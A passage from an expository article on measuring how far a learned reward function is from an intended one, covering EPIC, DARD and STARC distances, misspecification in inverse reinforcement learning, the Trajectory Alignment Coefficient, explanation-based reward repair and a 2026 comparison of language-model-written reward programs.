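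When all states are reachable, the worst pair of policies for the A/B/C agent is one that goes to A half the time and B half the time, and one that always goes to C. Both average 1 per step under the learned reward, so an agent following it has no reason to prefer the first. Under the intended reward, the first policy gets 1.5 per step and the second gets nothing. The loss is 15 out of a possible 20, or 0.75. The same calculation for the other learned rewards from the EPIC example gives these regrets, as shares of the range:

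| Learned reward for A, B, C | STARC distance | Worst-case regret, any two policies | Regret of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The distance closely follows worst-case regret, but not the regret of a fully trained agent. The agent trained on (2, 0, 1) goes to A and loses nothing. That reward's distance of 0.5 reflects comparisons that matter only if training stops early or the agent has to choose between two suboptimal policies. So if the robot will plan perfectly in that one environment, a tester can't reject a reward on its STARC distance alone.

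Gleave and colleagues argued that no distance can put a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments, and STARC is consistent with this. In their example of an environment where the agent's actions have no effect, every reward that depends only on states has a canonical value of zero, so the STARC distance between any two such rewards is zero.

### The angle between two rewards

Completeness has a geometric explanation. For any policy, list how often it makes each transition, with later steps discounted. This list is the policy's *occupancy measure*, η, and the return is the sum over transitions of frequency times reward:

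G_R(π) = η · R

Each policy's occupancy measure can be treated as a point, and the points for all policies fill a flat-sided solid. The reward is an arrow, and a policy's return measures how far its point lies in the arrow's direction. Shaping and redistribution change only the part of the arrow perpendicular to the solid, which does not affect the differences in return between policies. Projecting the arrow onto the space the solid spans removes that part.

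In the A/B/C example, we can describe a policy by the shares of time it spends in A, B and C. The shares add up to 1, so the policies form a triangle. The projected arrows for the intended and learned rewards, (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0), meet at 60°. The halved distance between two rewards whose arrows meet at an angle θ is sin(θ/2), which is 0.5 in this example, 0.71 for a right angle and 1 for opposite rewards.

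If a wall blocks C, the triangle shrinks to the edge between A and B, and both arrows point along it towards A. If the wall blocks A instead, the triangle shrinks to the edge between B and C, and the arrows point in opposite directions. When the angle between the arrows is wider, two policies that score equally under the learned reward can differ more under the intended reward.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors, so when one goes to zero, the other does too. They take this to mean that nobody should expect to improve much on STARC. But the constant factors can be large, and two such distances can rank two learned rewards in opposite orders when the rewards' distances are similar.

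Neither theorem gives a number for U, but we can get one from the proof for one version of STARC. If the tester divides each canonical reward by its range of returns and then takes the largest difference on any transition, U is 2/(1 − γ), or 20 in the example. For the learned reward (2, 1.9, 0), the canonical values are 0.7, 0.6 and −1.3. The largest difference from 1, 0 and −1 is 0.6, which becomes 0.03 after division by the range of 20. The bound is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6, so the agent can lose at most 60% of the range. The actual worst-case loss is 45%.

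EPIC's bound for the same reward is about 1,320, although no policy can lose more than 20. The STARC bound is far tighter, but for (2, 0, 1) it is exactly 1, which rules out nothing. Using the STARC bound also requires the range of returns, which a tester can find only by finding the best and worst policies for both rewards. With those policies, the tester can measure the regret directly.

### Where EPIC and DARD fall short

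EPIC is not sound by this definition, because a large part that two rewards share, but that has no effect on behaviour, can obscure differences in the small part that determines behaviour. Suppose there are two states, B and C, and two actions, left and right, each of which leads to B or C with equal probability.

| | Left, to B | Left, to C | Right, to B | Right, to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | 10.1 | −9.9 | 9.9 | −10.1 |
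| Learned reward | 9.9 | −10.1 | 10.1 | −9.9 |

Most of the reward depends on chance. On average, the intended reward is 0.1 for going left and −0.1 for going right, and the learned reward is the reverse. An agent trained on the learned reward always goes right, which is the worst possible policy. But the two rewards have a correlation of 0.9998, so the EPIC distance is only 0.01. VAL first averages over the random outcomes and gives a distance of 1. Better coverage would not help EPIC here, because every transition is possible and counts equally.

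The proof by Skalse and colleagues uses the same construction for any environment. It starts with two opposite rewards, shrinks both, and adds to each a large term that consists only of redistribution and points in the same direction for both. The regret stays at its maximum while the EPIC distance goes to zero.

EPIC's own bound still holds because it scales with the size of the reward, ‖R‖₂, which includes the part that depends on luck. In the example, ‖R‖₂ is about 10. With γ = 0.9 and a random starting state, K is 2, so the bound is 16 × 2 × 10 × 0.01/0.1 = 32. The agent loses 0.2 per step, a discounted total of 2. That is well within the bound, but it is also the most the agent could lose. Skalse and colleagues argue that it is better to measure regret against the range of returns, because an absolute loss has no meaning until we know how much the agent could have earned. They also extend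 EPIC's kind of bound from best policies to any two policies, in every environment with the same states and actions.

EPIC is not complete either. Suppose only one action in one state earns anything. Under one reward, it earns 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.01 if it moves to another. Under the other reward, the numbers are swapped. Whatever the dynamics, both rewards rank policies by how often they take that action, so they agree in every environment. But shaping and scaling can't turn one into the other, so their EPIC distance is above zero. With two states, two actions, uniform coverage and γ = 0.9, the distance is 0.76, larger than that between unrelated rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, add that redistribution alone can produce two rewards with an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 1.

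Skalse and colleagues' counterexample for DARD has three states in a loop, where both actions always lead to the next state, so all policies have equal returns. Both rewards are zero on the moves in the loop, but on impossible moves one rewards the first action and the other rewards the second. DARD gives the two rewards a distance above zero, so it is not complete. The counterexample works only if the comparison sample includes impossible moves. If the sample came from real runs, both canonical rewards would be zero everywhere, and the correlation would be undefined.

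Their other criticisms of DARD don't depend on the sample. Its last term depends jointly on s and s′, whereas potential shaping only adds a function of s to a function of s′, so a reward and its DARD canonical form may rank policies differently. Applying the canonical form twice can also give a different result from applying it once. They left open whether a small DARD distance guarantees low regret.

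### 49,152 pairs of random rewards

To test whether the theory matters in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated 192 random environments, each with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.95. Each action could lead to about five states. In each environment they drew 16 pairs of random rewards, some of them sparse, rescaled or shaped. Two random rewards are nearly always close to unrelated, so they moved from the first reward of each pair to the second in 16 equal steps and compared the first with the reward at each step. This gave 192 × 16 × 16 = 49,152 comparisons.

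For each pair of rewards, STARC found the best policy for each reward and calculated how much that policy lost under the other reward, as a share of the other reward's range of returns. The regret was the average of the two losses. STARC then correlated the regret with 223 measures. One was the regret itself, and the others were built from six ways to treat the reward first, seven ways to normalise it and six ways to measure the difference. The L2 norm adds up squares, and the L1 norm adds up absolute values. Weighted norms count each transition by its probability in the environment.

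| Treatment of the reward | Correlation with regret, L2 norms | L1 norms | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

VAL clearly beat EPIC and DARD in their original form, which uses L2 norms. It also beat EPIC in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. The best score, 0.876, came from a measure that subtracts the values without averaging over next states, so it is not a STARC distance. It reached that score only with a weighted norm, and DARD also came close to VAL with one. Skalse and colleagues suggest that weighting has a similar effect to removing redistribution, since it sets impossible transitions to zero and shrinks unlikely ones. If so, a tester who keeps EPIC or DARD could get part of the benefit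 by weighting the transitions.

VAL's clearer advantage is that its performance depends less on which norms the tester picks. As long as the tester normalises the rewards, VAL's correlation with regret stays between 0.707 and 0.873, while EPIC's ranges from 0.052 to 0.830. Without normalisation, no measure has a correlation above 0.333.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, the paper that introduced SRRD, calls the improvement over EPIC and DARD marginal. With L2 norms, VAL accounts for 73% of the variation in regret and EPIC for 61%. That difference is more than marginal, but VAL still leaves 27% of the variation unexplained, which is a lot for a tester judging a single reward.

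The experiment also favours distances in general, because moving from one random reward to another in equal steps spreads the error over all transitions. None of the pairs resembles Mirage, which was right nearly everywhere and badly wrong near one state. The comparisons are also not independent, because each group of 16 shares the same two rewards.

### Estimating the distance for a simulated arm

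A computer can calculate the distance exactly in an environment with 32 states, but Skalse and colleagues had to estimate it for Reacher, the simulated arm. Eleven numbers describe the arm's state and two describe its action. They trained a neural network to predict the values of a random policy, then compared the true reward with four others on sampled transitions. Because they did not halve the distance here, it runs from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards should be about 1.41 apart.

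| Reward compared with the true one | Correct distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0.90 |
| Second, less important target added | Not known, expected to be small | 1.26 |
| Random | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negated | 2 | 1.71 |

The order is right, but the shaped copy's distance should have been zero. On the halved scale it would be 0.45, nearly as large as that of the A/B/C agent's faulty reward. Skalse and colleagues explain that the calculation adds up absolute differences, so all noise counts as distance. Noise also makes opposite rewards look less opposite, which would explain why the estimate for the negated reward was too low. Equivalent rewards in PointMass had been less than 0.001 apart under EPIC, although those rewards were short formulas and needed no value network.

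A tester could use such estimates to rank several learned rewards, but not to certify one, because an estimate of 0.90 might come from a harmless reward or from one with a real fault. Measuring a shaped copy of the reference reward, as Skalse and colleagues did, at least shows how large the noise is, and a tester should not draw conclusions from distances near that level. Skalse and colleagues also built a reward that matched the true one on possible transitions and was random on impossible ones, the kind of case where EPIC gave misleading distances in the DARD experiments, but they reported no distance for it.

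### Does VAL bring back the cost of training?

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* argues that VAL undermines the reason for comparing rewards directly, because calculating values takes many rounds of updates and can take about as much computation as finding a good policy. In a large environment, this requires training a neural network for each reward.

VAL does avoid part of that work, because its policy stays fixed. Nobody has to search for good behaviour, so poor exploration can't make the test fail, as it could in the maze and in HalfCheetah. In a 32-state environment, the tester can find a fixed policy's values by solving 32 linear equations. The tester can also record the random policy's runs once and score them with every new version of the reward, whereas retraining needs new runs after each correction. Joar Skalse notes in a 2025 blog post about STARC that the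 alternative canonical form that makes the reward as small as possible is convenient for proofs but harder to compute.

The objection is still partly right. The Reacher estimates show that a learned value function can add more error than the tester can accept. If outcomes are random, VAL also needs an average over the possible next states for the same state and action. A simulator can repeat a step as often as necessary, but a real arm can't return to exactly the same position and cup angle. Because the fixed policy isn't optimized for high reward, a fault like Mirage's shows up only if the sampled transitions happen to include it.

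### When the robot's model of the teacher is slightly wrong

STARC has been more useful so far for proving things about reward learning than for testing robots. A robot that learns a reward from a teacher's behaviour has to assume how that behaviour follows from the reward, for example that the teacher always acts optimally, or that the teacher usually picks the better action but makes some mistakes. Skalse and Abate used a STARC distance to study how far off the learned reward can be when such an assumption is nearly right.

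They start with the discount. Suppose the agent can go from a starting state straight to a goal or make a detour through a middle state. We can change any reward by adding 900 for entering the middle state and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it. At a discount of 0.9, the detour's return changes by 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so a teacher with that discount behaves the same under both rewards. At a discount of 0.89, it changes by 900 − 890 = 10, which could easily make the detour look best. Larger amounts produce the same effect with an even smaller error in the discount.

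Skalse and Abate prove that if the robot's assumed discount is even slightly wrong, the learned reward is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one. This holds whenever actions affect what happens next. Two opposite rewards, at a distance of 1, can lead the teacher to behave identically. By the triangle inequality, whichever reward the robot infers from that behaviour must be at least 0.5 from one of them. Unrelated rewards are 0.71 apart by Skalse and Abate's formula, though they describe a distance of 0.5 as nearly unrelated. The faulty A/B/C reward is at a distance of 0.5.

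The same limit applies if the robot is wrong about the dynamics. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right moves straight right or diagonally up or down to the right, each with a chance of one in three. These numbers reproduce the effect:

| Move | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 3 | −3 |
| Diagonally right | 0 | 3 |
| Straight left | −3 | 3 |
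| Diagonally left | 0 | −3 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both rewards, and trying to go left earns −1. The STARC distance between the two rewards is therefore 0, and observing a teacher's behaviour isn't enough to tell them apart. On a dry floor, where the agent always moves straight, it goes right under one reward and left under the other, and the distance is 1.

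Small errors in the observed behaviour can also lead the robot to infer the wrong reward. A teacher who is almost indifferent between two actions might choose the better one 50.5% of the time, and would choose that same action 49.5% of the time if the reward were reversed. The robot would need to observe about 27,000 choices for a 95% chance that the majority favours the better action. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't help, because shaping can make a reward larger without affecting behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, no limit on errors in the observed behaviour, however strict, guarantees a distance below 1.

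In the model where the teacher picks better actions more often but not always, the robot can make the common mistake of assuming the wrong amount of randomness in the teacher's choices and still rank policies correctly. The mistake only changes the scale of the learned reward.

These are worst-case results, so a single pair of contrived rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. Few real teachers would have a reward that adds 900 at one step and takes away 1,000 at the next. Skalse and Abate note that better guarantees may be possible if the robot considers only simple rewards, provided the true reward is among them. In 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, cited in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrong models of the teacher caused large errors in the learned reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

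## Correcting a robot when only the teacher knows the intended reward

EPIC, DARD, SRRD and STARC all compare the learned reward with a second reward that somebody has written out or recorded. The teacher who dragged the arm away from the laptop has no such reward. Gleave and colleagues accept that comparison with a true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) explain in *Do we use the Right Measure?* that researchers studying robots that learn from people generally don't know a real user's reward, so they test their methods on simulated users whose rewards they chose themselves.

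### Stand-ins and clusters

One way around the problem is to use a stand-in for the intended reward, which Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting to a large set of human data. Suppose the stand-in's distance from the intended reward, ε, is 0.1. By the triangle inequality, a learned reward that is 0.05 from the stand-in is at most 0.15 from the intended reward, and one that is 0.3 from the stand-in is at least 0.2 from the intended reward.

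ε is hard to find. Gleave and colleagues imagine consulting the true reward a limited number of times, which suits a benchmark whose true reward is a slow program. A teacher can't give a number for each transition, so nobody can calculate how well the stand-in correlates with what the teacher wants. The stand-in is also a learned reward, so it can share the faults of the robot's reward. If the laptop never moved in the large data set either, both rewards may wrongly penalise the spot where it stood, and the distance between them will be small.

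Even a known error in the learned weights can be a poor guide to how the robot will behave. Wilde and Alonso-Mora give the example of a robot that drives along curved paths for a user who weights short paths and smooth paths equally, at 0.5 each. They compare two estimates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), which make the same angle with the user's weights.

| Estimated weights | Regret in one task | Regret with the goal elsewhere |
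|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.52 | 0 |

The two estimates rank in opposite order in the two tasks. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that limiting the angle, however strictly, does not limit the regret unless the angle is exactly zero.

When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest training several reward models with different techniques or data, measuring the distances between them and clustering those that are close together. They argue that larger clusters are more likely to be correct because several methods reached a similar result. They add that a tester could examine one model closely with interpretability tools and use the regret bound to extend some guarantee to the rest of its cluster, although that bound was very loose even with three states.

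Agreement between the models is good evidence only if they could have made different mistakes. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a self-driving car whose data include drivers stopping for people walking dogs, but no examples of dogs alone. The intended rule is to stop for people or dogs, but at least three other rules fit the data equally well.

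Suppose a car can meet five situations: a person with dogs, a person alone, dogs alone, a plastic bag and a clear road. Each rule gives −1 for driving on when the car should stop and 0 otherwise. The data contain only people with dogs and clear roads. The table gives Pearson distances from the intended rule, calculated without EPIC's canonical form.

| Learned rule | Distance on the data | Distance on all five situations |
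|---|---|---|
| Stop for people or dogs (intended) | 0 | 0 |
| Stop for people | 0 | 0.41 |
| Stop for any object | 0 | 0.44 |
| Stop only for people with dogs | 0 | 0.54 |

All four rules form one perfect cluster on the data. Adding the other situations separates them, but only if the models have learned different rules. Models with the same inputs and training data will often learn the same one. The models that Ngui and colleagues trained on corrections of the robot arm all learned to penalise the area where the laptop and cup had first stood. A tester who clustered them could have taken this shared mistake as confirmation that the models were right.

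A cluster of rewards can also reflect who supplied the data. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, rewards from the same agent tended to lie close together, and the classifier used this to tell agents apart. Five models that learned from one hurried teacher might agree because they all learned the mistakes the teacher made by rushing.

Disagreement between two rules is more useful. "Stop for people" and "stop only for people with dogs" are 0.44 apart on all five situations, so by the triangle inequality at least one of them is 0.22 or more from the intended rule. A tester can establish this without a reference reward, but doesn't learn which rule is worse.

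### The distance between the old reward and the new one

The teacher does have two rewards after a correction, the robot's old one and its new one. The distance between them shows how far the correction moved the reward. Write m for that distance and d for the old reward's distance from the intended reward. The triangle inequality then gives

|d − m| ≤ D(new, intended) ≤ d + m

If the old reward was at least 0.4 from the intended one and the correction moved it by 0.05, the new reward is still at least 0.35 away. This follows from the definition of a pseudometric, provided all the distances use the same coverage distribution.

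Rollout testing can refute but not confirm the claim that a correction brought the learned reward close to the intended one. In the A/B/C example, the intended reward is (2, 1, 0), and the old reward, (2, 0, 1), has an EPIC distance of 0.5 from it. The table shows three possible results of a correction.

| Reward after the correction | Distance moved | Range the inequality allows | Actual distance from intended |
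|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0.2, 1 | 0.03 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.87 |

The small change to (2, 0.2, 1) is not enough, because the agent still prefers C to B. A complete repair and a change that makes the reward much worse both move it by 0.5, so the size of the move doesn't distinguish them.

The starting distance, 0.4 or 0.5 in these examples, is hard to obtain. The teacher's correction shows that the old reward was wrong somewhere, but not that it was far off. Suppose the intended rewards are 2, 0.51 and 0.49, and the robot has learned 2, 0.49 and 0.51. The robot makes the wrong choice whenever A is blocked, but its reward is only about 0.01 from the intended one. A stand-in with a known error could supply the starting distance, but the tester could then measure the new reward against the stand-in directly.

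The argument saves work mainly when the true reward is available but takes a lot of effort to consult. For example, a tester might measure the distance between the original reward and the true reward once and find that it is 0.4. After each correction, the tester measures only the distance between the latest reward and the original. The repair can't be complete while that distance is below 0.4.

A reward-distance metric can help even when we don't know how far the old reward was from the intended one. If the arm now goes around the laptop but the distance between its old and new rewards is 0, the new reward is as far from the intended one as the old reward was. The improvement must then have come from the policy, and a new policy trained on the reward may repeat the old mistake. The sample used to compute the distance has to include the transitions that the teacher corrected, since otherwise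 a real change could also measure as 0.

A refuted fix may still be good enough for the robot's own workplace, as the A/B/C agent's reward was with A open.

### Scoring a reward against the teacher's rankings

A teacher who can't write down a reward can usually say which of two runs was better. Wilde and Alonso-Mora note that researchers already use such answers in user studies to check how well a learned reward predicts a person's choices on a separate validation set. They call these measures indirect because the result depends on which choices the set contains.

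Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the idea into a score for any reward, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC). A person ranks some runs, or compares them in pairs. A program calculates the return of each run under the reward and puts the same pairs in order. The score is

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

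In one example, a car can drive safely, stay parked or crash, with returns of 10, 0 and −50. A fourth option is risky driving, which ends safely 90% of the time and in a crash 10% of the time, for an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks risky driving above staying parked, though most people would prefer to leave the car parked. The other five pairs are in the right order, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, about 0.67.

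The A/B/C agent's learned reward also puts one pair in the wrong order. If the teacher ranks runs that end in A, B and C, the learned reward agrees with the teacher on two pairs and disagrees on one, so the score is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. If no run ends in C, the only pair is A and B, and the score is a perfect 1.

TAC evaluates the reward, not the robot's behaviour. The runs can come from any source, and calculating the score doesn't require training a policy. Once the teacher has ranked a set of runs, a program can rescore the reward after every correction without asking the teacher again. A drop in the score would be a sign that a correction had damaged something that was right before.

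Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping doesn't affect the score if both runs in a pair have the same distribution of starting states. If the starting states differ, shaping can reverse the order of the pair, just as it could distort Gleave and colleagues' correlation of returns. The proof also assumes that runs never end. In a ten-step clip with γ = 0.9, the potential of the last state still counts at 35% of its value, so shaping could change the order of two short clips that end in different places.

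### What people did with the score

Muslimani and colleagues tested TAC with 11 people with reinforcement learning experience. The task was a small gridworld in which an agent should spend as little time hungry as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. In each round, participants chose between two rewards, and a choice was correct if agents trained on that reward did better. Everyone saw 12 runs ranked by an expert's preference. Each participant worked under three conditions: with the rewards alone, with the TAC scores added, and with both the scores and a plot of the rankings added.

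| Information | Correct choices | Workload (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With TAC | 93% | 1.96 |
| With TAC and plot | 95% | 1.83 |

The "expert", however, was the task's own measure of success, the time the agent spent not hungry, and the same measure determined which choices were correct. So the study shows that people can use the score well when the ranking is right, but it doesn't show how reliably a real teacher's ranking identifies a good reward. Participants also chose faster with TAC, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the times exclude the time spent ranking the runs.

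A ranking of 12 runs is a small sample. Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 rewards on sets of runs of different sizes and compared those scores with scores from 1,200 runs. The average rank correlation with the 1,200-run scores was 0.83 for 12 runs, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. But they drew the small sets in the same way as the large one, with the food, the water and the agent's starting point always in the same places, so a fault that appears only when the food moves would be missing from every set. The researchers warn that runs from one region of states and actions can fail to reveal misalignment elsewhere, and recommend using runs of clearly different kinds, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards.

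The teacher doesn't have to anticipate the fault in the arm's learned reward, but a person or program has to produce a clip that reveals it. If one clip shows the arm passing over a laptop in a new position, the teacher will rank it low, which will expose a reward that penalises only the old position.

The follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human judgments. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips of a simulated spacecraft landing near a marked pad. Eleven practitioners watched 15 of the pairs, then tried to set a reward's eight weights to match that researcher's preferences. Five saw only the returns of both clips in each pair, and six also saw the TAC score. The researchers trained new policies on each participant's final reward, with five seeds.

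Policies trained on the TAC group's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs, compared with 20% for the other group. The difference was statistically significant, but with five or six people per group, the standard errors were about 20 points. Participants with TAC reported a lower workload, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. A score that rises as someone adjusts the weights doesn't identify which weight is wrong, and Muslimani and colleagues list a version of TAC for individual features as future work.

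They also removed the manual work by training the reward to maximise a smooth version of the score, called Soft-TAC. For each pair, with G₁ and G₂ as the returns of the two runs, it averages

y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where y is 1 if the person preferred the first run and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the function reacts to a difference. With the 148 comparisons, policies trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual training method, a difference that was not statistically significant. Policies trained on the simulator's standard reward always did.

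A high TAC on the pairs used for this training is no longer an independent check, so the teacher would have to keep some comparisons back. Soft-TAC also does little to correct pairs that the reward gets badly wrong. If the reward scores the wrong run so much higher that α times the difference is 3, the slope of the function is only about 1% of its maximum. Muslimani and colleagues consider this an advantage, because such pairs may come from human error or from something the reward's features can't express. For the robot arm, though, such a pair may be exactly the mistake that the teacher stepped in to correct.

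### Comparing reasons as well as behaviour

A reward can rank every run correctly for the wrong reason. Work by Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah at MIT separates agreement on the ranking from agreement on the reasons behind it. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), they argue that people will teach a robot faster if they can see where its understanding of their reward has gaps. Studying this requires measuring how well the robot's reward matches the person's when nobody can read the person's reward directly.

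Sanneman (2023) proposes four such metrics in *Transparent Value Alignment*, a doctoral thesis, and tests them in an experiment with human participants. The work is also the subject of a journal article, *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023). Sanneman analysed the results with factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why several scores rise and fall together. The analysis pointed to two:

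- *Feature alignment*: how similar the features and weights in the person's reward are to those in the robot's.
- *Policy alignment*: how similarly the person and the robot would act, given a particular reward.

A single number can miss a fault in a corrected robot. A teacher and a robot may both want to keep cups away from laptops but plan different routes, or they may choose the same route even though the robot is avoiding a spot on the table instead of the laptop. TAC would give that robot a perfect score if the laptop stayed on that spot in every clip. Comparing features could expose the fault without a new layout, but the teacher would have to say which features matter and roughly how much. A factor analysis shows how metrics relate to one another, but a separate test would be needed to show that a robot with high scores behaves well in new situations.

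In a series of further experiments, Sanneman also found a trade-off between giving users complete, direct information about a robot's reward and keeping their workload down. Higher-level summaries of the reward were a promising compromise, but the right summary depended on the task and the user.

### Asking the robot to explain its reward

REVEALE, the method that Mahmud and colleagues propose, uses explanations both to test a reward and to repair it. Brown and colleagues' "driver's test" can detect a bad reward but not correct it. REVEALE works in rounds:

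1. The robot learns a probability distribution over possible rewards from pairs of ranked runs and selects the most probable one.
2. A tester picks a situation from the data. The robot reports its reward there and how much each feature contributes.
3. The tester approves the explanation or rejects it. After a rejection, the tester either supplies the correct contributions or compares the explanation with one from another plausible reward.
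4. The robot discards rewards whose explanations conflict with the answers, selects the most probable of those left, and repeats the test until every explanation passes.

In *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024), the car that stops only for people with dogs gives this explanation when it meets a person with dogs:

| Feature | Contribution |
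|---|---|
| Person and dogs together | 0.50 |
| Person | 0.25 |
| Dogs | 0.15 |
| Any object | 0.10 |

The low figure for dogs suggests that the car might not stop for a lone dog, even though the data contains no such case. Mahmud and colleagues therefore argue that the tester doesn't need to foresee the situations missing from the data. However, the tester must notice that 0.15 is too low, and the robot's features must distinguish dogs from people.

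The method could also expose the error in the robot arm whose reward is −1 for each table step, 0 for each laptop step and −5 for each step over the place where the laptop first stood. This robot answered every question about routes correctly until the laptop moved. One way to compute contributions is to take the gradient, which measures how much the reward changes when each feature changes slightly. For a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the list of weights. The explanation would read −1, 0, −5, and a teacher would see that the laptop has zero weight. If the robot worked from camera images, the laptop and its original place would occupy the same pixels until the laptop moved, so an explanation that highlighted those pixels would look right even if the reward depended only on the place.

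A *saliency map*, another kind of explanation that Mahmud and colleagues tested, shows the size of each contribution but not its sign, so it would look the same for a robot that avoids laptops and one that seeks them out.

For rewards that are weighted sums, Mahmud and colleagues prove that one exact gradient explanation from the tester is enough to recover the intended reward. Since that gradient is the list of intended weights, however, the tester would be writing out the intended reward, which was impossible in the first place. Comparing two explanations is more realistic. To remove x% of the remaining possible rewards, measured by volume, it is enough to compare

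k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

randomly generated pairs. Each answer removes half, so removing 99% takes seven. This sounds more decisive than it is. With ten features, a region with 1% of the original volume can still be 63% as wide in every direction, because 0.63¹⁰ is about 0.01.

The answers also have to be right, because the version for weighted sums gives any reward that conflicts with an answer a probability of zero. If a tester answers correctly 95% of the time, the chance of seven correct answers is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. In the other 30% or so of cases, at least one wrong answer could permanently rule out the intended reward. For neural networks, Mahmud and colleagues use a rule that lowers a conflicting reward's probability without excluding it.

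REVEALE was tested in five small simulated domains, where the test cases had different starting states and risky-area locations. Its learned rewards were more accurate in unfamiliar states than rewards learned from rankings alone. With gradient explanations, policies trained on its rewards also avoided risky areas better in most domains.

Explanations of familiar situations are less informative when the reward isn't a weighted sum. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, the learned reward roughly matches the intended one in front of the mouth, where nearly all the data lie, so their gradient explanations would look similar there. Behind the mouth, the intended reward falls as the spoon moves on, while the learned one keeps rising. A tester who asked for an explanation there would find the fault immediately, without the robot having to move the spoon. But REVEALE takes its test situations from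 the data, so the tester would have to think of that position and add it.

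## Rewards written by language models: a 2026 test of both methods

A language model can take over correcting a reward. In *iterative reward design*, the model writes the reward as a short program, and a simulated robot trains on it. A person or program then judges the robot's behaviour, and the model revises the code. The simulators usually come with a reward that their makers wrote, so a tester can measure each revision's distance from that reward as well as run rollouts.

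*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for writing rewards with language models. It gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed. In each round, GPT-4 wrote 16 reward programs, and Eureka trained a new policy on each. GPT-4 then received the program whose policy had done best, along with a record of how each part of that program's reward had changed during training, and wrote the next 16. The final rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the 29 tasks.

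*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, compares methods of this kind under equal conditions. In most of them, Claude Opus 5 wrote eight reward programs in each of five rounds, so one search trained 40 policies. The model had no access to the environment's reference reward, although some methods used that reward to choose the best program in each round. In one round of a task where a robot arm had to press a button, the best program produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

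### Revision did not bring the rewards closer

The researchers measured the EPIC distance from each round's best reward to the reference reward for four methods, with ten seeds each. They used ten Meta-World tasks, in which a robot arm opens drawers or moves objects, and four MuJoCo tasks, which use simple simulated bodies such as HalfCheetah. They took the transitions from competent policies, namely Meta-World's scripted controllers and MuJoCo policies that they had trained on the reference reward.

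| | Meta-World | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the written rewards | about 0.2 (0.3 for one method) | 0.3 to 0.45 |
| Distance of random rewards | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Change over five rounds | up by at most 0.06 | between −0.10 and +0.08 |
| Rank correlation of distance with benchmark score | −0.08 | +0.08 |

The rewards started much closer to the reference than random ones, and revision didn't bring them closer. Across the 40 combinations of method and task on Meta-World, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. With ten seeds, a sign test is significant only if at least nine move the same way, which happens by chance about 1% of the time in each direction. Chance would produce about 0.4 significant rises, so the ten rises are probably real, though small. On MuJoCo, only one method's rewards moved closer, mainly on two tasks where its first rewards had been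 nearly random.

A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, so −0.08 and +0.08 mean that distance barely predicted which reward would lead to the higher score. Yet feedback improved behaviour on some of the harder tasks. Eureka's method was limited to 16 programs for each Meta-World task. For opening a drawer, inserting a peg and placing an object, a single round of 16 did worse than several smaller rounds.

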